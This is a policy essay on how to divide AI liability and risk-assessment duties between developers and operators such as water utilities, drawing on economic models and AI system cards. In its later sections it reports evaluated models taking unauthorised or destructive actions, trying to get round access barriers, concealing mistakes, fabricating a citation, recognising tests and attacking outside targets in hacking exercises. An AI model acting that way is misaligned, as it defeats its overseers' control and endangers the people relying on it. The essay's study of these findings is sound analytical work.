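Published arguments about AI and the cheapest cost avoider mostly concern liability, but some depend on who can assess a risk at least cost. Jack Solowey of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes one such argument in *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* (The Regulatory Review, 2024). He opposes the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, a US Senate bill that would make AI providers liable when people use their tools to break securities laws, unless the providers have taken reasonable steps to prevent it. He argues that when a broker or an investment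 adviser uses a general model, the firm is far more likely than the developer to be the least-cost avoider, partly because it may have its own compliance team.

Solowey thinks this usually holds for individuals too. Someone planning a particular activity can pay for legal advice about it, which will probably cost less than a developer's programme to guard against every possible violation. Similarly, an operator can study its own plant, while a developer would have to imagine every plant. Solowey is right that the user has an advantage when the relevant facts are about the user's plans.

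But Solowey compares one user's costs with what the developer would spend to protect everyone. If 100,000 users each pay $500 for advice that reveals the same fault in the model, they spend $50 million to find a fault that the developer might have found for much less. His example also works best for large, regulated firms. A big water utility with its own engineers is a lot like a brokerage with a compliance team, but a village water company may be more like the individual investor.

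Solowey also worries that full liability could bankrupt AI providers, and that people would sue them instead of the users who broke the law because the providers have more money. These may be good reasons not to make developers pay for everything, but they don't identify who could find a fault at the lowest cost. In the Regulatory Review essay, Solowey acknowledges that making one party clearly liable could reduce the legal system's administrative costs, but he expects worse incentives to outweigh this benefit. Making operators solely responsible would have the same administrative advantage and could also worsen incentives.

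In *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, John Wentworth (2023) describes a steam railway whose sparks set fire to a farmer's crops. The cheapest remedy may be for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. If contracts were free and everyone made the best possible ones, a railway that was liable for the fires would pay the farmer to plant it. In practice, Wentworth says, such contracts quickly become complicated and expensive. He would therefore usually put liability on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

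For a widely sold product, he thinks this is usually the designer, because some users will always be careless. He tells a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident, until someone put a small rubber wheel on its lever. A commenter on the post adds that a designer makes such a change once and saves every user from having to be constantly careful. The developer's $2 million test programme has the same advantage.

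Wentworth's argument is less convincing when the user is an organisation that can redesign the work. In one of his own examples, workers' compensation laws made employers pay for injuries in their factories regardless of fault. Employers responded with safety devices, rules and campaigns to get workers to follow them, and accident rates fell. Employers could put guards on machines they hadn't built, and a utility can similarly change the alarms, staffing and pump settings in its control room. Calabresi and Hirschoff also thought an employer might be better placed than a careless worker, because it knows that workers sometimes make mistakes and can choose equipment that is hard to misuse.

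Another commenter objected to Wentworth that the potential victim can often prevent harm more cheaply, since locking up an heirloom costs less than designing a backpack that can't carry a stolen one. The commenter expected that both the manufacturer and the victim should often take precautions, and warned that making one party pay for all the harm removes the other's reason to be careful. This is the joint-care problem again. Wentworth's rule of thumb works well for the huge dose in the earlier table, but it would miss half the solution to the invented reading.

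In *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, Segal (2026) argues that AI has made the traditional approach unworkable. The doctor, driver or loan officer closest to an injury often looks like the cheapest cost avoider but has no real control over the risks that led to the injury. Building on Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, Segal would concentrate liability on whoever can best observe, evaluate and govern an AI system's risks at scale. Signs of this ability include control over the training data, the model's design and the systems that monitor it.

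This is a useful safeguard against blaming a tired technician for approving a dose. But Segal's signs mostly favour developers, and a utility can remove some risks for the cost of a pump limit, without controlling any training data. The utility may also have control that the technician lacks. The technician is closest to the injury, but the utility deployed the AI, so an argument for protecting the technician isn't necessarily an argument for relieving the utility of responsibility.

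### Different hazards, different answers

*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example in which someone relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system, and almost anyone could be the cheapest cost avoider. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company deploying it could have added warnings, the platform that distributed the information could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. *Mapping AI Policy* concludes that reasonable people will disagree about which precaution was the cheapest or most effective. It also cites the law professors Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who found that neither the developer of a medical AI nor the hospital is exactly in the right position.

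The paper suggests starting with the type of harm. Developers and deployers may be best placed to prevent unpredictable failures such as invented facts, while users who deliberately misuse a system may be the right party to hold responsible. The developer and the utility could divide assessment of the dosing adviser in a similar way, since the developer can most cheaply count invented readings and the utility can most cheaply check the labels on its tanks. Looking for a single least-cost assessor of "AI risk" at the plant would probably pick the wrong party for at least one of these jobs.

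The answer can also change with time, because the best precaution in the short run may not be the best in the long run. Anderson argues in *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection* that economists' advice is indeterminate because they haven't settled which of the many causes of an accident a court should consider. This year, the cheapest way to prevent a dosing accident may be for each utility to limit its pump. Over five years, it may be cheaper for the developer to train a model that rarely makes the error. If regulators assigned the whole duty according to this year's costs, the developer might never do the research needed to find out whether this is cheaper.

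The party that can assess the risk at least cost may also bear only part of the losses. Suppose a $30,000 study would prevent a 1% chance of an accident that would cost the utility $2 million and people in a town downstream $6 million. The study is worth $80,000 to the utility and the town together but only $20,000 to the utility, which therefore has a financial reason to skip it. Even if the utility and the developer bargained perfectly, they could still wrongly decide against the study, because nobody from the town is taking part.

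*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* generally favours strict liability because it makes people account for the harm they cause, but would keep a negligence standard for harm to people who chose to deal with the injurer. The residents of the town downstream made no such choice. Even the utility's own customers had little choice, since most households can't switch to another supplier.

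Liability also gives a party less reason to prevent harm when it can't pay for all the damage. Suppose a small utility with $5 million in assets faces a 1% chance each year of causing $50 million in damage. The expected damage is $500,000 a year, but the utility can lose only its $5 million, so its own expected loss is at most $50,000 a year. If it considered only its own finances, it would refuse to spend $100,000 a year on an assessment and controls that would eliminate the danger. The developer may have far more money, but a large enough disaster could bankrupt it too, as in Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar example. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) finds that sharing losses, which lets the law use the resources of both parties, can be better than putting them all on one.

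A utility that could not cover $50 million in damage may still be able to afford a $30,000 site study, and a regulator can require the study without first deciding who would pay for an accident.

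## How a duty on one party changes what the other does

The cost comparison for a thousand utilities assumed that each party would do its share of the work whatever the law required of the others. But the developer may test less if the law makes every utility test its dosing adviser, and a utility may stop checking doses if the law makes the developer pay for accidents. Economists and computer scientists have modelled both responses, and their results depend on how the buyer pays the developer and whether the buyer can tell a reliable product from an unreliable one.

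### A game between a developer and a specialist

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe a game with two companies. One is a developer of general-purpose AI. The other is a specialist that adapts the AI for a particular market, much like an integrator. The game has five steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for one or both companies.
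2. The companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the technology to a safety level β0.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level β1, or leaves it where it is.
5. The product earns revenue, and the companies divide it as agreed.

Either company can quit if it expects to lose money, in which case both get nothing. Otherwise they have to meet the floors. In the simplest version, their profits are

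U_G = δrβ1 − c0β0² for the developer (the "generalist"), and

U_D = (1−δ)rβ1 − c1(β1 − β0)² for the specialist.

Here r is the revenue from each unit of final safety, and δ is the developer's share of it, between 0 and 1. The constants c0 and c1 set how expensive safety is for each company. Because the costs are quadratic, each further improvement costs more than the last. The specialist pays only for what it adds to the developer's work.

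The specialist moves last, so the developer has to predict how the specialist will respond. With no floor, the specialist adds (1−δ)r/2c1 to whatever level β0 it starts from. With a floor θ_D, it chooses the higher of θ_D and the level it would reach with no floor. It quits if meeting the floor would cost more than it earns, which happens when β0 is below θ_D − √((1−δ)rθ_D/c1) (Proposition 3.1). The developer then has only three options worth considering (Proposition 3.2). It can invest δr/2c0, as it would with no floors, or invest the least that meets its own floor θ_G and keeps the specialist in business, or quit.

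### How a low floor can reduce safety

Suppose r, c0 and c1 are all 1, and the companies split the revenue equally. Laufer and colleagues work out the first and last rows of the table, and the other rows follow from their formulas.

| Floor on developer | Floor on specialist | Developer's level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
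| None | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each contribute 0.25 to safety, so the product reaches 0.5. A floor of 0.4 on the specialist lowers the product's safety to 0.4, because it allows the developer to stop investing. Without the floor, a developer that invested nothing would make a profit of 0.125, since the specialist would still add only 0.25. With the floor, the specialist has to reach 0.4 alone. The developer gives up a little revenue but saves all its costs, so it makes 0.20 instead of 0.1875. The specialist's profit falls by almost four-fifths.

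In this example, floors between 0.375 and 0.5 make the product less safe. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by relying on the specialist. At 0.5 or above, the rule can't make the product less safe, although a very high floor could drive both companies out of the market. A regulator could avoid the problem by setting the floor no lower than the safety level the companies already reach. That would be harder with one rule for several industries. Laufer and colleagues give an example with three specialists in different markets, where a common floor makes the product less safe in two of them.

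Theorem 3.1 extends the result to any game of this kind with quadratic costs, safety as the only attribute and revenue that both companies share. In every such game, at least one floor below the unregulated level of safety makes the product less safe if it applies to the specialist alone. The theorem does not show that most low floors are harmful. The range of harmful floors shrinks as the developer's share of the revenue falls. If the developer received 20% instead of half, only floors between 0.45 and 0.5 would reduce safety.

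Renegotiating the revenue split doesn't necessarily help the specialist. Laufer and colleagues consider a floor of 0.49 and let the companies choose the split that maximises their combined profit. The companies give the developer about 88% of the revenue, which persuades it to invest again. But the specialist only breaks even, and the product still ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5.

### Floors on both companies

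In the last row of the table, floors on both companies double the product's safety and raise both profits by a third. The companies couldn't get the same result by simply promising each other that the developer would bring safety to 0.5 and the specialist would then bring it to 1. Once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist could stop at 0.75 and make 0.3125 instead of 0.25. The developer would be left with 0.125, less than if it had never made the promise. Knowing this, it wouldn't invest the extra amount. The floors solve the problem because neither company can back out of them.

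This is possible in every game that meets the same conditions (Theorem 3.2). For some small amount ε, both companies are better off with one floor set ε above the developer's unregulated level and another set 2ε above the unregulated final level. With the numbers used here, each company gains ε/2 − ε². The gain is largest when ε is 0.25, which gives the floors of 0.5 and 1, and disappears when ε reaches 0.5. If the floors go above 1 for the developer and 2 for the final product, both companies quit.

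A token duty on the developer isn't enough. If the specialist's floor is 0.4 and the developer's is 0.1, the developer still prefers to do the minimum, and final safety stays at 0.4. Raising the developer's floor to 0.12 makes doing the minimum unprofitable, so the developer goes back to 0.25 and final safety returns to 0.5.

In a June 2025 revision, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. Low floors still backfired in every game with quadratic costs where the companies would have invested in both without regulation. These include games where safety and performance don't affect each other's costs, games where working on both together is cheaper, and some where each makes the other more expensive, as long as the effect isn't too strong. A floor on the developer alone never backfired.

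The revision also notes that companies could write more elaborate contracts than a simple revenue split. A contract that fined the specialist for leaving safety below 1 might have the same effect as the regulator's floor, if the developer could measure safety and afford to sue.

### What the game leaves out

In the game, safety is a single quantity that each company can only increase. But an integrator that connects an AI model directly to a pump could easily make the model less safe than the developer left it. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in the revision that later training to improve performance can weaken a model's safety. Each company's work may also be useless without the other's, as with the flagged readings and the staff time to check them in the joint-care example. In the game, either company could make up for the other by spending more.

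The game leaves out harm to people. Safety matters to the companies only because it brings in revenue, so a product with a safety level of 0.4 is equally acceptable in a billing office and a control room, or in a village and a city. The game also assumes that the regulator can see exactly how safe the product is and punish any shortfall, whereas real regulators order risk assessments largely because they don't know how safe something is. An assessment may reveal that the dosing adviser is bad, but a duty to assess may not require anyone to improve it.

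The theorems are proved, but nobody has tested the game's predictions on real companies. Laufer and colleagues, whose work has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, thought it would be prohibitively difficult to measure the effect of each possible regulation directly. In a July 2026 essay for Fast Company Middle East, Laufer wrote that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law or show whether policymakers should choose liability, audits or taxes.

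The free-riding problem could still arise under a duty to assess. Suppose a regulator requires each utility to put 1,000 questions to its dosing adviser before using it. If those questions would reveal the same faults as the developer's own tests, the developer has a reason to cancel its tests and rely on the utilities to find them.

The developer has less room to do this if utilities can't complete their assessments without its results. A utility might be unable to estimate the rate of invented sensor readings at a reasonable cost, and would then have to reject the product. Similarly, in the third row of the table, where the specialist alone faces a floor of 1, the developer invests slightly more than usual because otherwise the specialist would quit. A demanding duty on operators can therefore lead developers to do some work, but only if operators can quit. In that row, the specialist does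 most of the work and makes no profit, while the developer makes more than twice as much as it did without regulation.

### When the operator buys a finished product

Most utilities would have a different relationship with their suppliers from the one in the game, where one party improves the developer's AI and the two share the proceeds. A utility that buys a dosing adviser pays its supplier a price, adds its own controls and suffers if there is an accident.

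The form of payment matters because a rule can backfire only if the developer would have invested in safety without it. Suppose the specialist in the example keeps all the revenue and pays the developer a small fixed fee. The developer earns the same however safe the product is, so it invests nothing even without regulation, and the specialist raises the product's safety to 0.5 by itself. A floor of 0.4 then changes nothing. If a utility pays a fixed subscription, its supplier might neglect safety, but a weak rule wouldn't be the cause.

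Suppliers still have to persuade customers to buy, and customers may pay more for safer products. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses a market with one AI provider and several competing firms. The provider invests in safety first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can do more safety training themselves before they compete for customers. Only the firms bear the losses from accidents, such as the damage to a travel agency's reputation when its chatbot gives bad legal advice.

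Tsoy finds no backfiring effect. Minimum safety levels for either the provider or the firms increase investment in safety, although strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their failure to model competition and bargaining directly. The timing of the fee probably matters too, because a provider that cuts its safety work in Tsoy's market then has to negotiate with firms that know they will need to do more themselves and will presumably offer less.

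Tsoy's assumptions about who pays the fee and who bears the losses fit a water utility better, but the assumption that firms compete fits it worse. Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits. A water company whose customers can't switch suppliers wouldn't face that pressure. The analysis also covers only lower-impact errors, not catastrophic ones.

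The backfiring effect is therefore too sensitive to a few assumptions to justify exempting operators from a duty to assess. The case for also placing a duty on developers is stronger. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit, which is also why the developer stops at 0.25 in the earlier game.

### Who checks the AI's answers

In Tsoy's market, the firms know how much the provider has invested in safety before they agree on a fee. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, assume that customers can't see that investment. They ask whether the developer or the operator should be liable when an AI system's confident but false answer leads to somebody getting hurt.

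In the model, an operator must choose between a risky action and a safe one, and the AI recommends one of them. With probability p, the AI is reliable and gives the right answer. Otherwise it is hallucinating, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The operator can pay to check a recommendation, which detects a hallucination with probability m and never flags a reliable answer. The developer can spend money to increase p, but the operator sees only the general standard of the technology, not what this developer has done.

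If the action would be harmful with probability q, and the operator acts only when the AI recommends it, then

chance of harm without checking = q(1−p)/2

chance of harm with checking = q(1−p)(1−m)/2.

De Chiara and colleagues illustrate their results with a case in which the risky action is worth 4 to the operator and is harmful 30% of the time. When it is harmful, it does 20 of damage to other people and 4 to the operator's reputation. Checking costs 0.2 and exposes 80% of hallucinations. The table applies their formulas to two starting levels of reliability. The last column gives the total expected gain to everyone, after subtracting harm, the cost of checking and the developer's investment.

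| Starting reliability | Who is liable | Reliability after investment | Does the operator check? | Chance of harm | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Operator | 60% | Yes | 1.2% | 1.43 |
| 60% | Developer | 72% | No | 4.2% | 1.38 |
| 80% | Operator | 80% | Yes | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | 89% | No | 1.6% | 2.19 |

If the operator is liable, it checks the AI's recommendations, but the developer doesn't invest in making them more reliable. The developer can't charge more for an improvement that its customers can't see, and it won't have to pay for accidents. If the developer is liable, it makes the AI more reliable, but the operator stops checking because the developer will pay for most of the harm. At both starting levels, accidents are more common when the developer is liable, even though the AI is more reliable.

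When the AI starts at 60% reliability, the checks are worth more overall than the improvement in the AI. At 80%, the improvement is worth more, because the AI makes fewer mistakes for the checks to catch. With these figures, developer liability is better when the starting reliability is above about 65%. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the best rule may change as the technology improves, from holding operators liable while checks are essential to holding developers liable once they aren't.

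A water regulator should be cautious about applying this conclusion to dosing. At 80% reliability, developer liability produces a larger total gain but more than twice as many accidents, which the public might not accept. The conclusion also depends on how much harm an accident does. With these figures, an operator that is liable for harm stops checking once the AI's reliability reaches about 89%. If the harm to other people were ten times greater, the operator would keep checking until the AI was more than 99% reliable.

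De Chiara and colleagues always prefer developer liability for low-risk actions, meaning those worth taking even without the AI's advice. The operator follows a favourable recommendation without checking it, no matter who is liable, so making the operator liable produces no extra checks and removes the developer's reason to improve the AI. By this reasoning, a utility might leave the quality of its billing assistant mostly to the developer while remaining responsible for the dosing adviser.

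An operator that cares about its reputation can be careful even when the developer pays for the harm. If the reputational damage it expects is greater than the benefit of the action, it may check more often than is efficient. It may also refuse to use the AI because it knows it won't check later and fears the embarrassment of an accident. A well-known water company might behave this way, since a poisoning would damage its reputation even if the developer compensated the victims.

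Good checks by the operator can also make a developer less careful. If nobody checks the AI's answers, a liable developer's benefit from making the AI more reliable is proportional to qH/2, where H is the harm to other people. If the operator's checks expose a share m of hallucinations, that benefit falls to (1−m)qH/2. When checks expose 80% of hallucinations, the developer has a fifth of its former incentive to prevent them. De Chiara and colleagues find that better checking can push the developer's investment below the efficient level.

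### Checking for appearances

One way to encourage operators to check an AI's answers and developers to invest in improving it is to hold the operator liable if it doesn't check an answer and the developer liable if the operator does. De Chiara and colleagues find that this rule can sometimes make operators careful without removing the developer's incentive to invest. But it also leads operators to check more than is worthwhile. Once the AI is good enough that operators stop checking despite being liable, the developer is no longer liable and has no reason to improve it further.

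The rule works worst when a court can see that the operator made a check but not what it found. An operator that worries little about its reputation may then pay for the check, discover that the AI was hallucinating and take the risky action anyway, because the developer is now liable. With the figures above, it would do this whenever the AI's reliability was below about 95%, and the check would prevent no accidents.

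A legal duty to assess could have the same weakness. If a regulator asks only whether a utility has assessed its dosing adviser, the utility can commission a report, file it and carry on as before. The regulator would also need to see the report's findings and what the utility did about them.

De Chiara and colleagues leave out some difficulties of real infrastructure. They assume that whoever is liable can pay for all the harm, but acknowledge that if one party couldn't, the best rule could change and regulation before any accident might be needed. They also consider only one developer. Their operator decides whether to check each recommendation as it arrives, so their results apply more to control-room supervision than to a site assessment done before anyone switches the adviser on.

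The conflict between making operators careful and making developers careful largely disappears if operators can see how reliable the AI is. The operator remains liable and keeps checking, but it will pay more for a more reliable product, so the developer has a reason to invest. In the example where reliability starts at 60%, it would rise to 72%, the chance of harm would fall to 0.8%, and the total gain would be 1.61, higher than under either rule when reliability is hidden. Requiring developers to disclose trustworthy test results could therefore improve safety without making them liable for every accident, if operators could understand the results and tell whether they applied to their own plants.

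## What each party knows and is able to assess

Requiring developers to disclose their test results would help a water utility only if the tests covered what goes wrong in a water plant. Frontier developers already usually issue a system card with each major release, a long document that describes their tests of the model, the results and the safeguards they have added. A utility considering a dosing adviser would want to learn from the card how often the model is wrong on similar tasks, how it tends to fail, what it does with unusual inputs, and when any of this changes.

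### A system card and the dosing adviser

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI released with the model on September 3, reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured accuracy on anonymised conversations in which ChatGPT users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. It warns that it expects the error rates to be much higher than in ordinary use, because it picked conversations likely to provoke mistakes. A utility therefore can't use these rates to estimate its yearly losses.

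Even the comparison with Sol is less informative than it looks. Suppose two models are equally accurate but make different mistakes. If someone collects the questions one got wrong and puts them to both, the other will do better. So if some of the flagged conversations came from Sol, the test would favour Astra even if Astra were no more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its security tests, where it expected older models to do badly on prompts designed to get past their defences. Astra may well be more accurate, but this test can't show by how much.

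A hospital gets something closer to its own work. HealthBench Professional tests models on tasks for clinicians, and Astra scored 64.7 against Sol's 60.5. These scores aren't percentages of correct answers. A response earns points for meeting criteria on a list, and a long response has more chances to meet them, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's responses averaged 3,185 characters, which gives

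68.2 − 1.47 × (3,185 − 2,000)/500 = 64.7.

This is a sensible way to compare models. But a hospital that uses a model to decide which patients see a doctor first wants to know how often the model would send someone having a heart attack to the back of the queue. Two models with the same score could differ a lot in how often they make that mistake.

OpenAI's results on how the models fail are more useful. In one group of tests, the models worked in realistic email, browser and sales applications, where OpenAI had deliberately made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated. The table shows how often Sol and Astra caused harm nobody had asked for, with and without a policy on when to stop and get approval.

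| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leak of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

(Some rates exceed the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI counted only the tasks in which that outcome could occur.)

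In a HAZOP, these would be failures of commission. An integrator that planned to let the adviser set the pump directly could learn from them that a model sometimes acts without permission, and that a written policy helped Sol a lot but Astra only slightly. The rates wouldn't apply to the plant, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble, and an adviser that controls one pump has fewer ways to go wrong than an assistant with access to a company's email.

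Another test is relevant to the pump's dose limit. OpenAI gave the models office tasks in which they had just met a barrier, such as a message denying access, and counted how often they tried to get around it. Sol tried in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that would plausibly have stopped many of the attempts. Still, an integrator who read these results would be wise to set the dose limit in the pump's own controller, where the model can't change it, rather than in an instruction to the model.

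For unusual inputs, the closest test to a dead sensor is one in which OpenAI asked a question that needed a web search but made the search tool unavailable. A model failed if its final answer didn't mention the problem. Sol failed about ten times as often as Astra. This is encouraging, but a missing tool is easier to notice than a sensor stuck on yesterday's reading, which still gives a plausible number. An adviser could pass OpenAI's test every time and still base a dose on the stuck sensor.

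The test results also depend on settings that the utility may never see. OpenAI reports many results at the model's maximum reasoning effort, but an integrator may choose a lower setting to save time and money. OpenAI's own products include standing instructions meant to stop the model from misrepresenting its work, while an integrator writes its own instructions. OpenAI left its instructions out of its deception tests, so the tests are a better guide to an integrator's product than to ChatGPT.

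OpenAI records changes to the card in a dated log at the top, which had six entries by the end of September. An entry on September 22 corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because OpenAI had set up the evaluation incorrectly. A hospital that downloaded the card on its first day would have had the wrong scores for 19 days before the correction, and would still have them unless someone checked the card again. By contrast, REACH requires chemical suppliers to send corrections to recent customers.

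The utility also can't tell what an update has changed by comparing its card with the previous one. OpenAI warns that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable, because its tests and graders change. The cards also go out of date quickly. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 matched or beat an earlier model on its internal cyber tests. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 led an independent ranking, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A utility that took ten weeks to study the September card would have finished about when the next model arrived.

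### What companies disclose about use

One card might be unusually good or bad for the industry. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 for what they disclose about building their models, the models themselves, and what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found companies most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and with what effects. A utility can manage without the training data. Information on use and effects matters much more to it, because a developer could report there that other utilities' advisers had confused two chlorine products.

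The 13 companies in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) averaged 41 points, down from 58 a year earlier. This fall probably exaggerates how much more secretive the companies have become. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) (the research paper rounds the average to 40) notes that the researchers also changed their criteria. The set of companies changed too, and without the four newcomers, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14, the average would be about 49.

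IBM scored 95, so most of what the researchers ask for must be possible to disclose, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses. Willingness seems to be the bigger obstacle. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a transparency report, but in 2025 only 30% did. When a supplier scores low, buyers often can't tell how it keeps track of problems after release, though, as Exame notes, a low score doesn't mean that the model is bad.

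Some information is public but scattered. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), two researchers at Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, went through more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to find out how well 13 model providers had documented use, effects and incidents. A village water company won't do that much research before it buys an AI system that advises on dosing.

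Developers sometimes report failures that outsiders would never have found. In September OpenAI disclosed six incidents from the previous six months, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. They included models concealing mistakes and fabricating a citation, which is similar to inventing a sensor reading. OpenAI also published a framework for tracking and reporting such incidents, which it adopted voluntarily because the industry has no common standard. A utility can learn from the incidents what to look for, but not how often to expect a similar failure, since six incidents could come from a thousand uses or a billion.

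### How well tests predict use

Even if a developer disclosed everything it knew, most of that would be about how its model behaves in tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in about half of the samples. Apollo, which had only three days for the work, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

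OpenAI tried to make its testing closer to real use by replaying 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to its models. It kept each conversation up to the final turn, then had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn while another AI model imitated the software tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's.

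The replay was fairly realistic. When OpenAI had a model guess which of two recordings was the original, the model picked Astra's replay 43% of the time, where a perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original conversations. But when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so awareness doesn't seem to explain its advantage. OpenAI treats the result as a better guide to how the model will behave inside the company than with customers, who do different work.

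An integrator could use the same method with a plant's control-room records. For each decision in the past year, the adviser would see the readings from that time and suggest a dose. An engineer would then compare the suggestion with what the staff did and what happened next. The records would include days when a sensor failed, and older ones might include a frozen pipe. The adviser could review a year's decisions in hours, with no risk to anyone's water. However, a different dose would have changed the readings that followed, so a replay can test single suggestions but not a week in which the adviser runs the plant. The staff's dose may also have been wrong.

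A small change in instructions can matter as much as whether a model is being tested or used. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly prohibited using it. The difference came from the kind of sentence that an integrator might write or forget to write. The institute doesn't yet know how far Astra acted this way because it suspected that the targets were fake.

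Figures from actual use are more convincing, where they exist. PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The water utility needs a figure like this, measured for one job in one place. A 4% failure rate may be fine for sorting parts, but a dosing adviser with that rate would make a mistake every two or three days.

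### Fifty thousand water systems

Only a few companies train frontier models, but there are many infrastructure operators, and they vary widely in size. The Environmental Protection Agency counts roughly 50,000 community water systems in the United States, defined as those that supply the same people all year. About four in five serve 3,300 people or fewer. Fewer than one in ten serve more than 10,000, but these supply about four-fifths of the customers.

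A regulator could therefore require only the bigger systems to assess their own AI products and still protect most of the population. The remaining systems supply tens of millions of people and would need someone else's help. If an outside engineer could assess 25 sites a year, visiting every system once within a year would take 2,000 engineers. If only 1,000 systems bought a dosing adviser, 40 engineers would be enough, though they would have to return whenever a plant or the product changed substantially.

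A small utility isn't equally bad at every part of the work. The judgements in the last column are rough.

| Task | What it takes | Could a small utility do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| List what bad advice could do to the plant | Years of experience with the equipment | Yes, with a list of prompts |
| Mark the adviser's suggestions right or wrong during a trial | Knowledge of dosing, and patience | Yes, in ordinary conditions |
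| Slip wrong suggestions into a drill | Believable mistakes that the staff haven't seen | With help |
| Decide whether published error rates apply to the plant | Statistics, and knowledge of how the tests worked | Rarely |
| Notice that the model has changed | A message from the integrator | No |

A technician who has run a small plant for 20 years may be the best person to carry out its hazard study but unable to interpret a system card. It would be better for an expert to turn the card into a page of questions the technician can answer, because having the expert do the whole assessment would waste the technician's knowledge.

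It is hard to know how many utilities already test the AI they buy. Most of the federal agencies that assessed AI in infrastructure told GAO that they lacked data on its uses and risks in their sectors. But they reported that their sectors had mostly adopted AI for functions that were already partly automated. This is mildly reassuring, since staff at such sites have some experience with failures of automatic equipment, but it is not evidence that anyone checked the new product carefully.

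### Public bodies as assessors

If small operators can't assess the risks, a public body might do it for them. The best evidence on how this would work is the 17 assessments that nine federal agencies submitted by January 2024, covering 16 sectors and one subsector. GAO checked each assessment for six activities that it drew from federal guidance.

| Activity | Assessments that fully did it | What the others lacked |
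|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 | Two were incomplete, one of them without its sources |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 | |
| Identify potential risks | 0 | Sixteen did part of this and one did none; only one estimated likelihood |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 | A measure of both the size of the harm and its probability |
| Identify remedies | 16 | One listed none |
| Match remedies to risks | 0 | Seven did part of this and ten did none |

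Sixteen assessments recommended remedies without determining how large any risk was. Some of the remedies were good, such as back-up systems and a switch to turn off an AI system that an attacker has compromised. But the assessments would not help a utility with money for only one remedy decide which to choose. One assessment mentioned "multiple strategies" for keeping networks reliable without naming any.

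The agencies blamed the short deadline, incomplete guidance and the rapid change in AI. More time doesn't seem to have been enough. The Department of Homeland Security issued a new template in August 2024, seven months after the deadline, and it still didn't fully cover likelihood. Neither did a framework the department published that November. An agency in Washington has neither the model's error rates nor the site data needed to estimate likelihood. It isn't surprising that the agencies got further in describing harm, since they could do that without asking anyone for data.

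The department agreed with GAO's recommendation to fix the guidance and said in December 2024 that it would finish by March 31, 2025. By February 2026 the work was still unfinished, and the target date had moved to March 31, 2027. The department told GAO that the government had paused the wider infrastructure policy for a review. GAO has waited more than a year for a template, which suggests that federal staff are unlikely to assess individual plants soon after each new model comes out.

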